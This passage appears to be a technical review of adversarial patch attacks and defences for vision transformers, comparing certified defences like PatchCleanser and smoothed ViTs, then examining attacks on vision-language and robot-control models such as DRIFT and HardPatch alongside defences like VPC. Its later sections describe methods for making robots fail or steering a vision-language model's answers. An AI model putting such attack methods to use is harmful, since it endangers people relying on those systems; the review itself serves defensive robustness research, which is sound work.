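Each strip shows at most 19 of the 32 columns in a 32-pixel patch, so at least 13 columns, or about 41% of the patch, are hidden in every view. The proof still counts all 50 strips that overlap the patch as lost. If slices of a patch usually have little effect, a smoothed ViT should resist ordinary patches much better than its certified accuracy suggests, though an attacker could optimise the slices to work separately.

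Narrow strips work less well when the object is small, because few of them show enough of it. Huang and colleagues showed this with convolutional networks by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures inside their 32-pixel frames. When the pictures were 20 pixels wide, the typical lead fell below the 16 votes needed for certification, and certified accuracy dropped sharply.

Chen, Li and colleagues improve the strip method by training a ViT in stages to reconstruct hidden parts of the image from the visible parts. They also restrict attention to the tokens within each strip. Their model, ECViT, is a ViT and is different from the hybrid of the same name that Khanal and colleagues tested.

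### Certified accuracy by patch size

The table gives ImageNet results in percent, all for base-size ViTs. The three patch sizes are about 22, 32 and 39 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. PatchCleanser and CertMask use different masks for different patch sizes, so their clean accuracy varies slightly. A dash means the table has no figure for that size.

| Defence | Output | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
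|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | label | 83.8–84.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| CertMask | label | 84.1–84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| PatchCensor | label, with a warning if unverified | 81.8 | – | 67.1 | – |
| Smoothed ViT, 19-pixel strips | label | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| ECViT, 37-pixel strips | label | 78.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 37.3 |

PatchCensor's figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because detecting a possible attack is easier than recovering the correct label. PatchCleanser also tested Minority Reports, an older detection method, using PatchCleanser's masks, and certified up to 74.3% of images against a 2% patch. When tuned to a clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports certified about 60%, similar to PatchCleanser.

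These percentages also measure something different from the accuracies in earlier sections. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% is the share of images on which no 32-pixel patch can succeed, including patches not yet devised. STRAP-ViT's 78.8% is its accuracy against one kind of 40-pixel patch, made without knowledge of the defence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list the two figures side by side and conclude that STRAP-ViT is the better defence, but PatchCleanser's accuracy against any particular patch within its size limit can't be lower than its certified accuracy and may be much higher.

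ViTs do better than convolutional networks under both kinds of masking. Against a 2% patch, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images with a ViT and 53.0% with a ResNet. Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% with their smoothed ViT and 28.1% with a convolutional network of similar size. This is probably because ViTs tolerate missing squares, as Naseer and colleagues found. The models also differed in accuracy on unmasked images, but only by 2.5 points for PatchCleanser.

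Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows. *PatchCleanser* reports 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80% at that size. The masks for the larger patch have to be so big that two of them can hide most of the object, although the model usually recognises the clean image with one mask.

### What the guarantee costs

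PatchCleanser loses less than one point of clean accuracy with a ViT, so its main drawback is speed. With 36 masks, it averaged 672 milliseconds per image. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds and kept clean accuracy at 82.7%, but certified only 44.3% of images against a 2% patch. That setting probably used four masks, which would each have to be 128 pixels wide and cover about a third of the image.

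Smoothed ViTs lose more accuracy on clean images. Smoothing lowered the accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ViT-B from 81.8% to 69.3%, although widening the strips to 37 pixels raised it to 73.2% and hardly changed certified accuracy. To save time, the smoothed model discards tokens from fully hidden squares before the first attention layer, but it still took 31.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images, compared with 0.95 seconds for the ordinary model. Using only every tenth strip cut the time to 3.2 seconds and lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 38.3% to 36.9%.

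### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee fails as soon as the patch is larger than the defender assumed. For example, none of PatchCleanser's masks for a 32-pixel patch fully covers a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 in both directions, because the patch extends one pixel beyond the first mask and starts one pixel before the second. The best mask hides 94% of the patch and leaves an L-shaped line of 65 pixels. Those pixels are unlikely to fool the model, but the proof no longer rules that out.

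Above its stated patch-size limit, PatchCleanser relies on partial alteration, because its masks still hide much of the patch but not always all of it. Even in the worst position, some mask covers at least 81% of a 40-pixel patch and 67% of a 50-pixel one. If hiding half of an ordinary patch is usually enough to stop it, PatchCleanser may often work beyond its limit. But an attacker who knows the mask positions could place the patch where the masks cover least of it and optimise the part that stays visible.

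Other certified defences have similar limits. Lyu and colleagues assume the patch size is known, and Huang and colleagues require an upper bound on it. Salman and colleagues note that each version of PatchGuard, an older certified defence (unrelated to the anomaly detection study of that name), certifies 0% of images against patches larger than the size it was set for.

Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. PatchCleanser's certification depends only on the masks, so if a defender prepares for a 64-pixel patch, the 46.1% certified accuracy also holds against every smaller square patch. That is about 16 points lower than when preparing for exactly 32 pixels, but clean accuracy barely changes.

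The patch's shape matters too, because a long, thin patch can stick out of a square mask even if its area is small. PatchCleanser used masks for six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares of that area alone.

Defending against several patches is harder still. PatchCleanser can handle two if the defender tries every pair of masks in each round, but the model has to be right under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, this would require checking 66,711 combinations per image instead of 666. On 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Each additional patch also increases the lead that a smoothed ViT needs. With 19-pixel strips, a 22-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 80 votes. Three such patches in separate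 columns would require more than 240, which is impossible with 224 strips.

A patch and a decoy elsewhere in the image also count as two altered regions, so a certificate for one patch does not cover them. PatchCleanser doesn't use attention to decide what to hide, so the decoy can't mislead it by changing which regions get the most attention.

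## Do the findings hold for multimodal models and robots built on vision transformers?

Many newer systems use a ViT only as their first stage. In a vision-language model, the ViT turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes those tokens with the user's text to generate an answer. A vision-language-action (VLA) model works similarly but outputs movements for a robot. Both kinds often use familiar ViTs such as DINOv2, so one would expect the same weaknesses. But nobody seems to have tested either kind by covering more and more of a finished patch, so there is no direct evidence on whether altering half of it is enough to stop the attack.

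Results for multimodal models and robots may differ from those for classifiers. A classifier uses only the class token, whereas a language model can usually attend to every image token, so the remains of a damaged patch can affect its output more directly. A robot acts many times during a task, and each movement changes what its cameras see next. It may recover from a brief mistake, or one bad movement may knock the object out of reach. A second camera may still have a clear view. A robot also has no correct label to restore, and it fails whenever it doesn't finish the task.

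### How a small sticker makes a robot fail

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π0 and π0.5, two VLA models that produce each short sequence of movements by refining random noise in ten steps. Tae and Lee optimised a universal patch of 32 by 32 pixels, placed over the gripper in the wrist camera's image, to disturb the first refinement step as much as possible.

Without a patch, π0 succeeded 95% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate. A DRIFT patch cut that success rate by 99.8%, while random pixels in the same place cut it by only 3.7%, so hiding part of the gripper explains little of the effect. Breaking π0.5 required a 64-pixel patch. In the five attacked runs that Tae and Lee traced, the robot closed its gripper within seven control steps, long before it got near the object.

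For one task, they also measured how attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction was spread over the wrist image. The patch's region received 1.7% of that attention in a clean run and 28–33% in the early steps of a failed run. They count the region as 3.5% of the image's 256 tokens, or nine tokens. DRIFT's objective has no attention term, so the patch was not explicitly optimized to draw this attention.

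If the nine tokens drew attention equally, the toy calculation used earlier for classifiers would give each a score about 2.5 higher than the other tokens. Blanking four of the nine would lower the patch's share of attention from 30% to 19%, and halving each patch token's score advantage would lower it to 11%. But the measurement averages over all layers and heads, so a few heads or a single token could account for most of the attention.

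The patch is also badly aligned with the 14-pixel-wide squares that the model cuts the wrist camera's image into. At the position Tae and Lee give, it fills four squares and partly covers eight more. This doesn't hurt the attack because the camera moves with the gripper. A sticker on the gripper stays in the same place in the image, so the attacker can optimise it for that place.

Tae and Lee then limited how far the pixels could move from the uniform grey starting colour during optimisation. The attack cut the success rate by at most 8.2% when the limit was 5% of the pixel range, but by 97% when it was 10%. If the starting colour was mid-grey, no pixel in a finished patch is more than half the range away from it, so fading the patch 90% of the way to grey would bring it within the 5% limit and should nearly always stop the attack. Fading it by 80% would only guarantee that it falls within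 the 10% limit, at which the attack can still succeed.

### Compressing the image

JPEG compression stores an image's fine detail less precisely as the quality setting falls, so it alters the whole patch even when the patch's location is unknown. At quality settings of 75 and above, the DRIFT attack still cut task success by 75–100% on two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and by 38–94% on a third. At settings below about 50 to 60, it cut success by 12% or less on all three.

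The exception was the fourth group, made up of longer tasks, where the reduction in success stayed at 16–21% even under the strongest compression. Some of that may come from the sticker hiding part of the view, since a random patch cut success on the same tasks by 8.8%.

An attack is more effective on compressed images when the attacker plans for compression. When Tae and Lee included JPEG compression at quality 50 in the optimisation, the reduction in success rose from 2% to 28.7%, which is still far below the attack's effect on uncompressed images.

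Compression also seems to work less well against some other patches. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch using only the start of a robot's run, then kept it in view for the rest. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPEG compression and blur gave limited protection against this patch.

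### Removing the patch for part of the time

A defender can remove the whole patch for part of a robot's run, which has no equivalent when a model classifies a single photograph. Tae and Lee tested this on a small scale by giving π0 the patched image in only one of the ten refinement steps. An error introduced at an early step shrank at first, then grew about threefold, even though the model received the clean image from then on. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies adversarial effects that persist in VLA models after the patch is gone.

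Horiba and colleagues made a patch appear three or ten times during each run. They also tested a defence that changes the model's internal state instead of the image. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the internal state as a combination of a few learned features. They found one feature that rose whenever the patch appeared. When a simple classifier detects the patch, the defence subtracts some of that feature from every token h:

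$$\tilde h=h-\lambda\,z\,d$$

d is the feature's direction, z is how active the feature is, and λ is the fraction removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 500 runs per setting. "Always on" means the defence subtracts the feature whether or not it detects a patch. SmolVLA is a smaller VLA model.

| Patch appearances | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, on detection | π0.5, always on | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, on detection | SmolVLA, always on |
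|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

When the patch appeared three times, π0.5's success rate fell by less than 8 points, but SmolVLA's fell by more than half. Hiding a patch most of the time may therefore be enough to protect one robot but not another.

The defence helps only a little. With 500 runs per setting, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, so the only convincing gain is the rise from 26.0% to 32.4%. Oddly, the always-on version also did worse on π0.5 with three appearances than with ten.

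In a smaller test, subtracting 20–30% of the feature worked best, and subtracting more did worse. The always-on results suggest that the feature also plays a part in normal behaviour, so removing too much of it is itself harmful. Because subtracting the feature leaves the patch's pixels in the image, this result does not show that altering 20–30% of a patch is enough.

### Masking tokens until the image and the robot's pose agree

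A defence by Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, comes closest to measuring how much of a patch's influence a defender has to suppress. A robot knows its pose from sensors in its joints, which a patch can't affect. The defence, called VPC, uses the pose to work out where the robot should appear in the image. It then checks which of the ViT's tokens look like a robot, and computes

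$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k}w_k\,\min_{j\in R}\lVert p_k-p_j\rVert^2}$$

where p_k is the position of token k, R is the set of tokens where the robot should be, and the weights w_k are larger for tokens that look more like a robot and add up to one. D is small if the robot-like tokens are in the expected place. Many patches raise it, either by creating robot-like features where the patch is or by suppressing the real robot's features.

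If D exceeds a threshold, VPC ranks the tokens outside the expected robot region by how strongly their pixels affect D. It masks the top-ranked token, recomputes D, and continues down the list until D falls below the threshold or it has masked a set number of tokens. Masking a token stops every token in the ViT from attending to it.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA is a VLA model that outputs movements as a sequence of discrete tokens. UADA patches push the movements away from the correct ones, while VLA-Hijack and EDPA disrupt the ViT's features.

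| Model | Attack | Without VPC | With VPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenVLA | UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 |
| π0 | None | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| π0 | VLA-Hijack | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| π0 | EDPA | 81.5 | 92.3 |

On a real robot arm running OpenVLA, a patch reduced successes from 19 out of 20 to 5. With VPC on, the robot succeeded 16 times.

These are large recoveries, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many tokens VPC masked or the maximum it was allowed to mask, so readers can't tell whether it masked a third of each patch or all of it and some of the background. A token count would settle much of this, and the defence must already produce one every time it runs. The count would still be an imperfect measure of how much masking the robot needs, because VPC stops when the image and the pose agree, and the robot may become able to do the task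 at a different point.

The masking may also be incomplete. As described, it stops other tokens in the ViT from attending to the masked ones, but the masked tokens still produce outputs. If the language model receives those outputs, it also receives part of the patch's content.

VPC has a weakness too, because it never masks tokens where the robot should be and so could not mask a gripper sticker like DRIFT's. Wang and colleagues varied the patch's distance from the robot, but the closest positions they report were at least one token away.

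They tested attackers who knew about the defence. On OpenVLA, patches that kept D low or preserved the robot's features became less effective as these constraints were tightened, until the patches had little more effect than random noise. Neither attack was designed to distort the token ranking, for example with a decoy that used up the masking allowance.

Their comparison also shows that attention doesn't reliably reveal patches on some of these models. ARMRO, the attention-based defence for ViT classifiers, had average detection scores of 0.83 to 0.96 against patches on OpenVLA. On π0, it scored 0.92 against VLA-Hijack but only 0.51, about chance, against EDPA.

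*CertVLA* (2026) does not need to find the patch. According to Wang and colleagues, it masks the image repeatedly and checks that the resulting actions agree, which gives certified protection but requires several model runs per decision.

### Spreading the attack over several squares

In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models with access only to their text output. Their method, HardPatch, divides the image into 49 squares and blanks each one in turn to see how much the answer changes. It then fills the most influential square with adversarial noise and adds more squares, up to four, until the attack succeeds.

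The attack counts as successful if the similarity between the model's answer and a target text, such as "Unknown", is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table averages the results over four models and three tasks on photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image collection.

| Image | Similarity to the target text |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.453 |
| At most 1 square attacked | 0.655 |
| At most 2 squares | 0.745 |
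| At most 3 squares | 0.814 |
| At most 4 squares | 0.845 |
| At most 4 squares, then random rotation of the image | 0.789 |

Ai and colleagues call the attack robust to rotation. The fall takes eight of the twelve averages behind the last row below the 0.8 threshold, though it looks small. The same average could also result from very different effects on individual answers. If rotation returned some answers to the unattacked level and didn't affect the others, it would have stopped about one attack in seven. The researchers don't state the angles, so we can't tell from the test how much rotation the attack tolerates.

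Average similarity was also below 0.8 (0.75 to 0.79) after smoothing, JPEG compression and colour distortion on all three models tested on ImageNet. By the attack's own criterion, these simple treatments work better against it than would be expected from its claimed robustness.

The table may approximate the effect of removing squares from a finished set of four, which nobody tested. HardPatch's algorithm optimises the squares one after another. If it leaves the earlier ones unchanged, the rows for three, two and one squares show what remains when a defender restores the most recently added ones. Restoring the last two of four would then leave about three quarters of the rise in similarity, although the average would be below the threshold for success. Restoring the first two, which cover the most influential parts of the image, might weaken the attack more.

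Blanking every attacked square should largely restore the original answer, because it leaves an image with blank squares and no noise. When Ai and colleagues tested such images by blanking the squares without adding any noise, three models gave answers with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 to the originals.

### When one patch steers attention to another

*Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on detectors with deformable attention, in which a source patch redirects attention to a target patch. Together, the two patches altered less than 0.4% of the image and reduced an object detector's average precision to 0%. The attack looks easy to break, because a defender can cover either patch.

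Covering the source should remove most of the target's influence. The supplement to the published version, *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), explains that the source magnifies the target by directing the tokens' attention to it. Without the source, few tokens would attend to the target, although those that did would still pick up adversarial content.

Covering the target may be less effective. Alam and colleagues also tested source patches with no target patch, which drew attention to an arbitrary place. These patches did substantial damage when they were large or numerous enough, because tokens that attend to the wrong place miss the information they need. I infer from this that the source in a finished pair could still do harm without its target, but Alam and colleagues describe no experiment that removes either patch from a finished pair.

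An attacker can also add extra patches as backups. Adding source or target patches strengthened the attack, and in a system that combines seven cameras, patches in only some of the views reduced detection accuracy to 0%. These patches covered about 0.1% of the total image area, which at the stated patch sizes means roughly three of the cameras had patches in view. Tokens from one camera can attend to positions in all the others, so an unpatched camera does not necessarily give the system a reliable view.
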